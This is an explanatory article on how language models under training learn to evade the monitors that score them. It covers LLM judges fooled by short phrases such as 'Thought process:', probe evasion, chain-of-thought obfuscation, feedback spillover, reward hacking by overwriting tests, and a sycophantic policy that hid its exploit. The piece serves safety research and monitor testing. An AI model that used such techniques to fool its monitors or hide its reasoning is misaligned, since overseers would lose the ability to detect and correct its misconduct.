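# How AI models learn to evade the monitors they are optimized against

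## What a monitor scores, and two ways a bad output gets past it

AI monitoring means checking an AI system's behaviour for mistakes and misconduct, during training or in use. Large language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers leave most of the checking to automated monitors. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their limits well.

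A developer may use a monitor's scores to choose which of several answers to return, or to train the model to score better. Both uses create *optimization pressure*, meaning that they make outputs more likely because the monitor scored them well. This is a problem because outputs that get a good score by mistake become more common, along with those that deserve one.

### Policies and monitors

When a developer trains a language model to solve maths problems, the model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy is a probability distribution over outputs, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces output $y$ given prompt $x$. The developer cannot grade hundreds of thousands of answers by hand, so a second language model, an *LLM judge*, grades them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The judge receives the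 question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and returns YES or NO. The policy gets a *reward* of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO, and training then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

In one of their own runs, the policy's responses shrank to under 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many were just openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no mathematics after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct.

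A judge is one kind of *monitor*, which here means anything that scores a policy's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for a bad property, such as a wrong answer in the maths example. A *reward model* gives a number instead of a verdict, and developers typically train it on comparisons between answers to the same question. A *safety classifier* is a model, often a small one, that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. An *activation probe* calculates a score from the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained such probes to detect when a coding model cheats by overwriting the tests meant to check its code.

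Real systems combine these. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use an LLM to review an agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring as layered, with activation probes at the bottom, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent.

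Behind a judge's verdict there is often very little machinery. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, studied judges whose whole decision is the first token they generate. Just before that token the model holds a raw score, or logit, for every word it could produce, and the verdict depends on

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}.$$

The judge answers "No" if $F$ is above zero and "Yes" if it is below zero. $F$ is a linear function of a single internal state, so a response gets a reward if it shifts that state far enough in one direction, whether through a correct solution or a phrase that happens to shift it the same way.

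### Counting the errors

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers, 700 of them wrong. The judge accepts 70 of the wrong answers and rejects 15 of the 300 right ones. Its *miss rate*, the share of bad outputs that it passes, is 70 out of 700, or 10%. Its *catch rate* is the remaining 90%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of good outputs that it flags, is 15 out of 300, or 5%. The judge grades 91.5% of the answers correctly, but 70 of the 355 answers that earn a reward, about one in five, are wrong.

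In the literature, "false positive" has two opposite meanings, depending on what counts as a positive. For a judge that grades answers, a positive is usually a correct answer, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepted. For a detector that looks for misconduct, a positive is a bad output, so a false positive is an acceptable output that the detector flagged.

| Term | What it measures | Name where "positive" means correct | Name where "positive" means flagged |
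|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Bad outputs that pass | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
| Catch rate | Bad outputs flagged | True-negative rate | True-positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | Good outputs flagged | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |

Zhao and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean a miss rate, the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts. They report an alarming 67% for Qwen2.5-72B when the output is only the phrase "Thought process:". Wong and colleagues use the term in the detector sense, so when they set their monitors to a 5% false-positive rate, the monitors flag one honest output in twenty. AISI also uses the detector sense for a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor to reduce false positives, then estimated its false-negative rate on cheating that people had identified by hand. The type of monitor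 doesn't reliably indicate which sense is meant, because Wong and colleagues also apply the detector sense to an LLM judge, which rates suspicion from 0 to 10.

Li and colleagues calculate their rates using only prompts on which the judge correctly rejected the original response, so the rates leave out wrong answers that the judge would have passed anyway. Their headline figures are *ensemble* rates, which count a prompt as a miss if any string in a large pool fools the judge. They report rates above 90% for most judges by this measure, while the median single string fooled the judge on about 30% of prompts.

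A miss rate also depends on both the monitor and the set of outputs it scores. The judge in the worked example misses 10% of the wrong answers that the policy writes today. If the policy shifts to a kind of wrong answer that the judge passes two times in three, the miss rate rises to about 67%, even though the judge hasn't changed. A validation score from before training doesn't reflect this rise, because the validation set contains the old kind of wrong answer.

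### Two different searches

There are two ways to look for a bad output that passes. *Post-hoc perturbation* starts from a finished output $y$ and searches for an altered version that looks less suspicious but keeps the content:

$$\min_{y' \in C(y)} s(y').$$

Here $s$ is the monitor's suspicion score and $C(y)$ is the set of versions of $y$ that still do what $y$ did. In the maths example, someone takes a wrong solution and, without correcting the mathematics, tries additions until the judge outputs YES. A variant alters the activations that a probe reads without changing the text.

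*Evasion in generation* has no particular output to protect. The search runs over policies, that is, over ways of distributing probability across all possible outputs:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The reward $r$ comes wholly or partly from the monitor. The formula does not require the policy to preserve an earlier answer. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the policy stopped writing solutions rather than disguising its wrong ones.

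*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) draws a similar distinction between human attackers. Some must preserve the content of an example they did not choose, while others may submit any input that carries a certain payload. The paper compares a spammer who needs one particular message to get through a filter with a spammer who needs only some message to get through. The second spammer has far more freedom, and a policy under training has at least as much. Any payload requirement on the policy comes from the parts of the reward other than the monitor's score. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, an output earns the main reward only if it passes the tests, honestly or by overwriting them, so an evasive output has to cheat successfully and also escape the monitor. The maths judge supplied the whole reward, so an output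 needed no payload and a single word was enough to earn it.

The searches also differ in which strings they can find. Li and colleagues compare the strings' *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Attack strings built by following a model's gradients have perplexities between 1 million and 100 million, so a policy would never sample them. The strings that Li and colleagues found by searching a judge's next-token predictions have perplexities between 1 and 100. A judge's weakness to gibberish therefore matters if outsiders can submit text, but matters much less if the concern is what a policy will learn.

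Li and colleagues ran both kinds of test and found only a loose connection between the results. When a short string replaced the whole response, the ensemble miss rate exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. When they appended the strings to an intact wrong solution, which is true post-hoc perturbation, the average miss rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. They then trained policies against one of the Qwen judges without supplying any strings. Five of ten runs on one maths dataset, and three of ten on another, collapsed into outputs that the judge wrongly passed. A designer who had seen only the append-only figure would have underestimated the risk of this happening in training. The replacement figure would have been a better warning, though it doesn't measure how often a policy will find such a string.

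Post-hoc perturbation has the longer history. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of adversarial machine learning, dates the field's first work to 2004, with attacks on linear spam filters. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from the same era, describes spammers who distorted words so that filters missed them but people could still read them. The subject became famous a decade later, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to an image's pixels could make a strong classifier mislabel it. Many papers on defences against small changes followed. Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes small. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can crop the picture without bothering the viewers. They preferred to define an *adversarial example* as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and they treated the subject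 as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

### Three points at which evasion can arise

| Point | What does the searching | What the search can use | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation | A person, or a program or model that a person directs | A finished output, plus the monitor's verdicts or its internals | Yes |
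| At selection | A rule that keeps the best-scoring or first passing draw | Several outputs and their scores | No |
| In the weights | A training algorithm | Scores on many thousands of the policy's own outputs | No |

**After generation.** How much damage an attacker can do depends mostly on their access to the monitor. An attacker who has the monitor's weights (the *white-box* setting) can compute which change lowers suspicion fastest. An attacker who sees only its verdicts (the *black-box* setting) has to guess and check, and the defender can limit the number of guesses. Gilmer and colleagues note that it also matters who moves first. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. The defender loses this advantage if the method adapts to the monitor. The same happens when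 a policy is trained against the monitor, since each repair to the monitor then changes what the policy learns to write.

**At selection.** The simplest selection rule is *rejection sampling*, which draws outputs until one passes the monitor, then returns that one. The result is the original distribution restricted to outputs that pass. With the judge from the worked example, this cuts the share of wrong answers from 70% to about 20%. Suppose the same judge is used on harder problems, where the policy is right only 2% of the time. Wrong answers that pass then make up 9.8% of all draws (98% times the miss rate of 10%), and right answers that pass make up 1.9%, so about 84% of the returned answers are wrong. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but the policy now produces very few right answers for it to accept.

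*Best-of-n* draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. With graded scores, it can select outputs with very rare flaws. Suppose one output in a thousand has a feature that the monitor scores above every honest answer. The chance that at least one of n draws has the feature is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 1.6% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000, and best-of-n returns such an output whenever one is drawn. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this rule with a softer version that picks a candidate at random, with odds that rise with the score. The softer version reduces the "winner's curse", the tendency of the top-scoring candidate to have a score that is too high.

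The score that a selection rule maximizes is the *proxy score*. It stands in for a *gold score*, a more trusted measure such as expert review. The gold score is usually too expensive to obtain for every output, and it is seldom perfect itself. An error in the proxy does harm only if it changes the ranking of outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount, which leaves best-of-n's choices unchanged. Wahi also points out that the optimizer need not represent the monitor's weakness, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on those that exploit it.

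The same thing happens when developers select among prompts. Wahi reports a production case in which an automated revision of a system's instructions raised the share of the system's stated rationales that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Unlike an unlucky best-of-n draw, a prompt like this affects every later answer, although people can read it and revert it.

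**In the weights.** Developers can also fine-tune a policy on the outputs that survived selection, which writes the selection rule's mistakes into the model. Reinforcement learning repeats this cycle of sampling, scoring and updating many times. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the algorithm draws a group of G outputs from the current policy, and the monitor scores them. Each output's *advantage* is its reward relative to the group:

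$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the output's own reward, $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes every token in an above-average output more likely and every token in a below-average output less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one batch of outputs can change the policy.

Only score differences within a group matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all the outputs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal, "however many of those rollouts were wrong". Suppose a problem is too hard for the policy, and all 16 of its answers are wrong. If the judge rejects them all, the group gives no reward signal. If the judge mistakenly passes one, that answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and the other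 15 have about −0.26 each. If the judge had passed half the group, each passing answer would have had an advantage of only 1. A single false pass on a hard problem therefore gets one of the strongest pushes that GRPO can give, and no correct answer in the group competes with it.

The next training batch comes from the updated policy, so a reinforced flaw appears and earns reward more often. Best-of-n doesn't have this effect because it leaves the policy unchanged. Training also samples many outputs. Wong and colleagues trained for up to 400 steps with 256 outputs per step, or up to 102,400 outputs in a run. A flaw present in one output in a thousand would appear about a hundred times in a run of that length, even if its frequency never rose. How soon a flaw earns reward depends on its *exposure*, which is how often the starting policy produces it times how often the monitor misses it.

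### The KL penalty as a brake

The usual brake on all this is a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from a reference policy, normally the one it started as:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If the starting policy answers with the single word "Solution" once in 10,000 times and the trained policy always does, the divergence is log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. Best-of-n sampling can raise the divergence to at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so the original version of GRPO subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from its objective. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04.

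What the penalty can achieve is clearest in the ideal case, where training maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence and runs to the end. *GARDO* (2025), a work on image generators, gives the known solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$Z$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. If the judge awards only 0 or 1, the solution multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, whether the output is right or wrong. The penalty therefore leaves the ratio of right to wrong among passing outputs the same as in the starting policy. As β shrinks, the solution approaches the rejection-sampling result, where 84% of answers on the hard problems are wrong.

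Actual runs can end up worse than this. GRPO rescales its rewards and stops before reaching any optimum. The policy also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a phrase that passes on most problems can spread to problems the policy used to solve. Something like this probably happened in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, where KL divergence surged as the responses shrank. A large divergence is a reason to look at the outputs, but a small one is only weak reassurance because, as Wahi notes, a slight shift can be enough to concentrate probability on an exploit close to where the policy began.

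*AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describe maths training that omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. This removes a limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* also keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This filter is sensible when the grading is reliable, but with a fallible judge it would discard the hard problems on which the judge rejected every answer and keep those on which it mistakenly accepted one.

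### Evasion without sight of the monitor

In ordinary GRPO, the policy cannot see the monitor's weights or prompt, and the monitor's verdicts affect it only through updates to its own weights. Wong and colleagues found that a policy can still learn to evade a probe under these conditions, even though nothing shows it which direction to move its activations. When they subtracted a penalty from the reward each time a probe fired, the policy first drifted towards kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, which they call *semantic evasion*. After cheating had become common, *representation evasion* followed, in which the policy's internal activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text.

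The policy was a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained without a chain of thought, so it had no written reasoning in which to plan evasion. It may still have planned inside the network, but trial and error is enough to explain the result. Intent could still speed up evasion. A more capable policy that knows about the monitor might try evasive outputs early or hide its reasoning in an encoding, and GRPO would reinforce those outputs just as it reinforces ones found by chance.

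## Tracing which training signals reach the monitor

Wong and colleagues deliberately put their probe's output into the reward, so anyone who reads their setup can see how it affected the policy. A commercial training pipeline is harder to follow because it may combine several rounds of training, each with its own graders and filters, and some of its data may come from earlier models. A monitor the developer meant to keep out of training can still influence the weights.

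For each monitor, a developer has to check whether the monitor's verdicts affect the model's weights by any route, and whether any other training signal changes the text or activations that the monitor scores. For example, even if nobody has ever trained on a chain-of-thought monitor's scores, a penalty applied elsewhere may have removed the evidence from the reasoning.

### Routes from a verdict to the weights

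The easiest way to trace training signals is to work backwards from the finished weights, listing every stage of training that changed them. For each stage, the list records what set the reward, who or what supplied the labels, and how the developer chose the data. The last step is to check the list for the monitor, or for anything trained on its verdicts.

Training signals reach the monitor most directly through a term in the reward. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the visible tests on Python problems while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. They picked a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the checkpoint's hacks.

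Developers also open this route by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and a separate error had exposed under 0.01% of samples in one of those models. Redwood suggests that someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. This would almost certainly have revealed the 8% error (the chance of missing it is about 0.02%), but would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing the smaller one. Redwood also suggests a test that works at scale, which is to change only the reasoning in a trajectory and check whether the reward changes.

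OpenAI found a similar mistake in its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measured effect of the reasoning on the grader's rewards, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood largely accepted the conclusion that the damage was small, but pointed out that neither check would detect a rare effect. If the policy mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those, it would penalize 15 of every million trajectories overall. A large enough run might still train the mentions away.

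A monitor's verdicts can also reach the model less visibly, through labels. If labellers use those verdicts, such as the output of a lie detector, to compare answers, the reward model learns from them and passes them on to the model being trained. The monitor doesn't run during reinforcement learning, so searching the training code for its name would find nothing. Filtering has a similar effect. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a method in which developers train one model without safeguards, remove the outputs that a classifier flags as reward hacking (getting reward without doing the task as intended), and train a second model on the rest. The second model isn't trained on the classifier's score, but it learns from any reward hacking the classifier missed, and in the experiment the essay cites, it still hacked.

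Monitors also influence which runs survive. The same essay retells an example by Matt MacDermott, in which a developer has many ideas for training a model and only 10% of them produce an aligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and draws a new idea at random, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

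MacDermott expects that penalizing failure during training would leave the chance near 10%, because in his example a small change to the weights can turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. This 10% is a judgement about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 50% also depends on drawing each new idea without regard to earlier failures. A developer who studies why a run failed and adjusts the next one until it passes has begun to search for ways past the test, though much more slowly than gradient descent does. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags is also a search of this kind, on a smaller scale.

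A monitor's verdict can also affect the weights through people who act on it. If engineers respond to a flag by fixing the test suite that the policy was exploiting, the policy can no longer cheat that way, even in cases the monitor would have missed. This is much safer than penalizing the cheating that the monitor detects, which leaves undetected cheating rewarded.

Finally, training signals can reach the monitor through earlier models. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of their predecessors, so a new model could inherit reasoning habits from a run that nobody has traced. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its own chain of thought. OpenAI calls this control an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but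 the finding is a reason to trace where the training data came from.

### Feedback spillover

OpenAI researchers showed that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can produce *obfuscation*, in which the bad behaviour continues while the evidence disappears from the reasoning. They therefore proposed training only against monitors that see the output, and keeping the chain of thought for a monitor whose scores have no effect on the model. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that this separation can fail, because a penalty on the output can suppress the same content in the reasoning, an effect they call *feedback spillover*.

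To see why, write $z$ for the chain of thought and $o$ for the output that follows it. The reward is a task reward $T$ minus a penalty $P$, and both depend only on the output. A basic policy-gradient method changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(T-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; (T-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\,\big].$$

The first term changes how likely the reasoning is, and the second changes how likely the output is. The penalty appears in both terms, even though nobody scored the reasoning.

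Its presence in the first term causes *conditional* spillover. Each token depends on the ones before it, so innocuous reasoning tends to precede innocuous output. Suppose a policy always solves its task by cheating and receives a reward of 1 for success, with 1 subtracted if the output mentions the cheating. The output mentions it 80% of the time when the reasoning discusses the cheating and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The average reward is therefore 0.2 when the reasoning discusses the cheating and 0.8 when it doesn't. Training favours the reasoning that omits the cheating, and the policy cheats as often as before.

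The second term causes *parametric* spillover. It is supposed to change only how the model writes outputs, but the same weights also produce the reasoning. A model that learns not to mention something in its outputs may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

Each mechanism has its own mitigation. *Reward targeting* removes $P$ from the first term, so the reasoning is rewarded only for solving the task. *Mind and face* uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so the two terms update different weights. In principle, neither is enough alone. If two models are trained with an ordinary reward, the reasoning model still gets more reward when its reasoning leads the other to write a clean output. If a single model is trained with reward targeting, both terms still update the same weights.

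Drori and colleagues tested this in three environments, averaging each result over ten runs. In each environment, the reward combined a binary task reward with a penalty for some property of the output. They applied the same check to the chain of thought to measure detection, but never trained on that measurement.

In the first environment, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit the answer through a Python script. The experimenters randomized the accepted answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read it from the script. They penalized outputs that contained the word "verifier" or, in separate runs, outputs in which an LLM judge found mention of reading the script. Under either penalty, the model nearly always submitted the accepted answer, but its reasoning mentioned the answer's source less often. Combining the two mitigations eliminated the spillover and kept the reward high.

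In an earlier version of this experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the judge penalty on outputs lowered the judge's score for the reasoning from about 0.32 to about 0.13. A higher score means more talk of reading the script. The success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. In one run four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 and the success rate was 87%, above the shorter runs' average of 82.6%.

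The second environment asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty if the output contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded form disappeared from the reasoning too, and the combined mitigations restored most of it. In the third environment, Qwen3-4B answered questions with randomized answers that it could learn only from a hint in the prompt, with a penalty for mentioning the hint. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Each mitigation alone preserved detection but lowered the reward, and the two together brought the reward close to zero.

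According to the paper's abstract, the mitigations improve the trade-off between monitorability and task performance. That is a fair description of the first two environments but not the third. Running separate models for reasoning and output would also be a large change to a production system, whereas reward targeting only changes how the update assigns credit.

### How much the experiments show

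In the polynomial environment, the experimenters defined the bad behaviour as writing the expanded derivative. A reader objected that once the policy stops writing it, the bad behaviour has stopped and nothing is being hidden. The experimenters agreed that this was not obfuscation. The result is still evidence that an output penalty can change how a model reasons, but the evidence for hidden misconduct comes from the other two environments, where success means that the policy used the forbidden source.

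Another researcher raised several objections to the earlier terminal experiment:

- The hack was easy and needed little or no reasoning.
- The policy trained on a single task and could learn tricks specific to it.
- The experimenters built the reward to cause obfuscation. The judge saw the policy's explanation of its command, but not the command itself.
- Cheating was the only way to earn the task reward.
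- The effect was modest, and it came with a lower success rate.

The experimenters accepted the caveats about the setup but replied that the effect had been easy to produce. The forbidden words were the first they tried, and although they adjusted the judge's prompt to make the output penalty work, they did not try several judges to find spillover. The longer run also weakens the last objection, because the score on the reasoning fell further without success declining, though this was only one run. The later environments show that the effect isn't limited to one puzzle, but each policy still trained on one task at a time.

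The first and fourth objections matter more. If a hack requires no written reasoning, the policy loses nothing by leaving the reasoning out. The experimenters say their results don't contradict earlier findings that obfuscation is rare when the reasoning is *load-bearing*, meaning that the model must write it to reach its answer. And because the policies had no honest way to succeed, the experiments can't show how often a penalty would lead a policy to behave honestly instead. They show that spillover happens, but its size in a large production run is unknown. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because training their outputs in effect optimizes the chain of thought too. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause.

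### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Training that affects the chain of thought doesn't always make it less informative. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a method that Max Kaufmann and colleagues proposed for predicting the effect before training. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The output part determines which computations the model needs to perform, and the other part determines which words it may write while performing them. The prediction depends on whether the permitted words can still describe the necessary computations.

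| Relation between the two parts | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Reasoning text that scores well forces computations that improve the output | Rewarding sound steps in a derivation | Improves |
| Orthogonal | Some text both scores well and accurately describes the computation | Rewarding reasoning in capital letters | No change |
| In-conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that the output reward calls for | Rewarding passed tests, however obtained, while penalizing talk of cheating | Falls |

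The scheme assumes that the model's reasoning starts out transparent and contains the important computation. A policy restricted to capital letters can still write that it is going to cheat, so this constraint does not harm monitoring.

In the coin-flip environment, a model follows a sequence of flips and reports the final state, while a monitor looks for reasoning about coins. A length penalty that conflicted with this task pushed the model towards abbreviations so short that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. Other rewards on the reasoning text left the tracking readable. Not every length penalty conflicts with its task. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three such methods on three models and finds harm in some settings but not others.

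Kaufmann and colleagues classified reward pairs in this environment and in a second one, where a model inserts backdoors into code, and then trained models on them. As they had predicted, monitorability collapsed under the in-conflict rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. The in-conflict rewards were also much harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier attempts to induce obfuscation failed. These results cover only two environments. They also support the prediction that in-conflict rewards reduce monitorability better than the prediction that aligned rewards improve it, because the reported result for aligned rewards is only that monitorability did not drop.

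The scheme can miss spillover. If a developer penalizes only outputs, the part of the reward that depends on the chain of thought is zero, so the scheme shows no conflict, but training can still remove the evidence from the reasoning. A cautious designer can allow for this by classifying each output penalty as if it also applied to the reasoning. A penalty for mentioning a hint would then conflict with a task that the policy can solve only by using the hint, while a penalty for profanity would probably conflict with nothing. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. The research they would like to see includes broader versions of the scheme.

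Even if tracing the training signals reveals no conflict, the reasoning may not be readable. Anwar and colleagues point out that ordinary training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a good output, but gives no reward for keeping details that only a monitor needs.

### Whether obfuscation carries over to new tasks

A leave-one-out experiment on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B tested whether a developer could contain the damage by penalizing outputs in a few environments and relying on the chain-of-thought monitor everywhere else. It used four sets of multiple-choice questions with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's belief. The reward favoured answers that exploited the leak, although the instructions told the model to ignore it. Each policy trained on three of the sets and 800 ordinary questions, then was tested on the fourth set and on a new one in which a user holds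 a dangerous medical belief. A penalty for revealing the exploit applied either to the chain of thought or only to the summary that followed it.

Under both penalties, policies exploited the leaks in the unseen tasks, and the monitor flagged little of their reasoning. In one example, a policy that had trained only with the summary penalty, and never on medical questions, pretended to be unsure about basic first aid for burns, then endorsed the user's choice of essential oils.

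The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so they demonstrate that transfer can happen but not how often. A further test removed the formatting tags that had marked the leaked information during training. With the larger model and the penalty on its reasoning, obfuscation still transferred when the held-out set was code selection or leaked scores. It did not transfer when the held-out set was sycophancy, and the fourth case gave a divergent result. As in the spillover experiments, the exploits needed no written reasoning, and transfer may be weaker when the model needs its reasoning to do the task. Even so, confining penalties to other tasks does not guarantee that a monitor is unaffected, so the trace has to cover everything the policy has trained on.

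### A worked trace

The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a real pipeline for teaching a model not to take covert actions, such as lying to a user. A model first produces reasoning and actions with a list of principles in its prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the same reasoning and actions without the list. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards only outcomes, not the reasoning.

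Suppose a developer adopts this pipeline and wants to rely on a chain-of-thought monitor after release. The developer uses that monitor to remove suspicious examples before fine-tuning, adds a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning, and releases whichever of 20 checkpoints the monitor flags least. A second monitor, not used in any earlier step, checks the chosen checkpoint.

| Signal | Carries the first monitor's verdict? | Can change the reasoning that it scores? |
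|---|---|---|
| Removal of flagged examples | Yes | Yes, through the data |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | Only through the filter | Yes, directly |
| Outcome reward | No, unless the grader sees the reasoning | Yes, through spillover |
| KL penalty | Indirectly, through the fine-tuned reference | Yes |
| Choice of checkpoint | Yes | Yes, by selection |
| Second monitor's check | No | Only if a failure leads to another attempt |

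Because of the filter, a low flag rate after fine-tuning is weak evidence of good behaviour. The developer can avoid this by filtering with a different monitor, preferably one that looks at actions.

Fine-tuning on the reasoning would affect the monitor even without a filter. It teaches the model to cite the principles, and the model could learn to cite them without basing its actions on them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this kind of fine-tuning is probably acceptable because the reasoning and the action both follow the principles, but its author admits the argument is vague. The developer should therefore check that the cited principles affect what the model does.

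For the outcome reward, the first step is Redwood's test, which alters the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. Even if it doesn't, spillover is still possible. The risk is highest where a covert action can earn more reward than an honest one and the grader penalizes only the covert actions it detects. In those cases, the developer can use reward targeting and include some tasks where success proves that the model acted covertly. If the monitor flags fewer of those successes as training goes on, the reasoning has become less informative. On ordinary tasks, a falling flag rate could instead mean that the model has become more honest.

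The KL penalty contains no judgement about behaviour, but it may still affect whether a model's reasoning reveals reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI compared two runs in which models learned to reward hack. The model trained with a KL penalty produced reasoning that did not match its output, while the model trained without one reasoned openly. Two runs are too few to establish the cause, but the penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the reference model's usual text, which rarely discusses cheating, while the reward changed what the model did. In this pipeline, the reference model was also trained on filtered examples. A short comparison run without the penalty would show whether it matters here.

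The choice of checkpoint is the easiest signal to remove, because the developer can choose by task performance instead. The second monitor's result is the best evidence in the pipeline, as long as its mistakes differ from the first monitor's. If the checkpoint fails the second monitor's check and the developer adjusts the data and retrains, that result has influenced the weights too, and the next attempt needs a new monitor.

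## Testing the monitor with altered outputs and altered activations

Once a developer knows which monitors the training signals reach, the cheapest way to look for weaknesses in them is a *static test*. The tester takes bad outputs that the monitor catches, alters each one deliberately, and counts how many now pass. For a set of alterations $A$ and bad outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the result is a miss rate:

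$$M(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the monitor passes } a(y_i) \text{ for at least one } a \in A\big].$$

Testing a monitor with altered outputs and activations measures what it accepts, without needing a policy to write anything. The test can therefore estimate the miss rate in a flaw's exposure, but not the propensity, which depends on what a policy actually writes.

Because the test counts a prompt if at least one alteration fools the monitor, the result can only rise as the tester adds alterations. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, Li and colleagues' best single string fooled one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, on 33% of prompts. Their best ten strings fooled it on 62%, their best seventy on 71%, and all 936 on 99.85%. Ten strings that Zhao and colleagues had picked by hand fooled the same judge on 68%. Most of the automated search's advantage on this judge therefore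 came from the number of strings.

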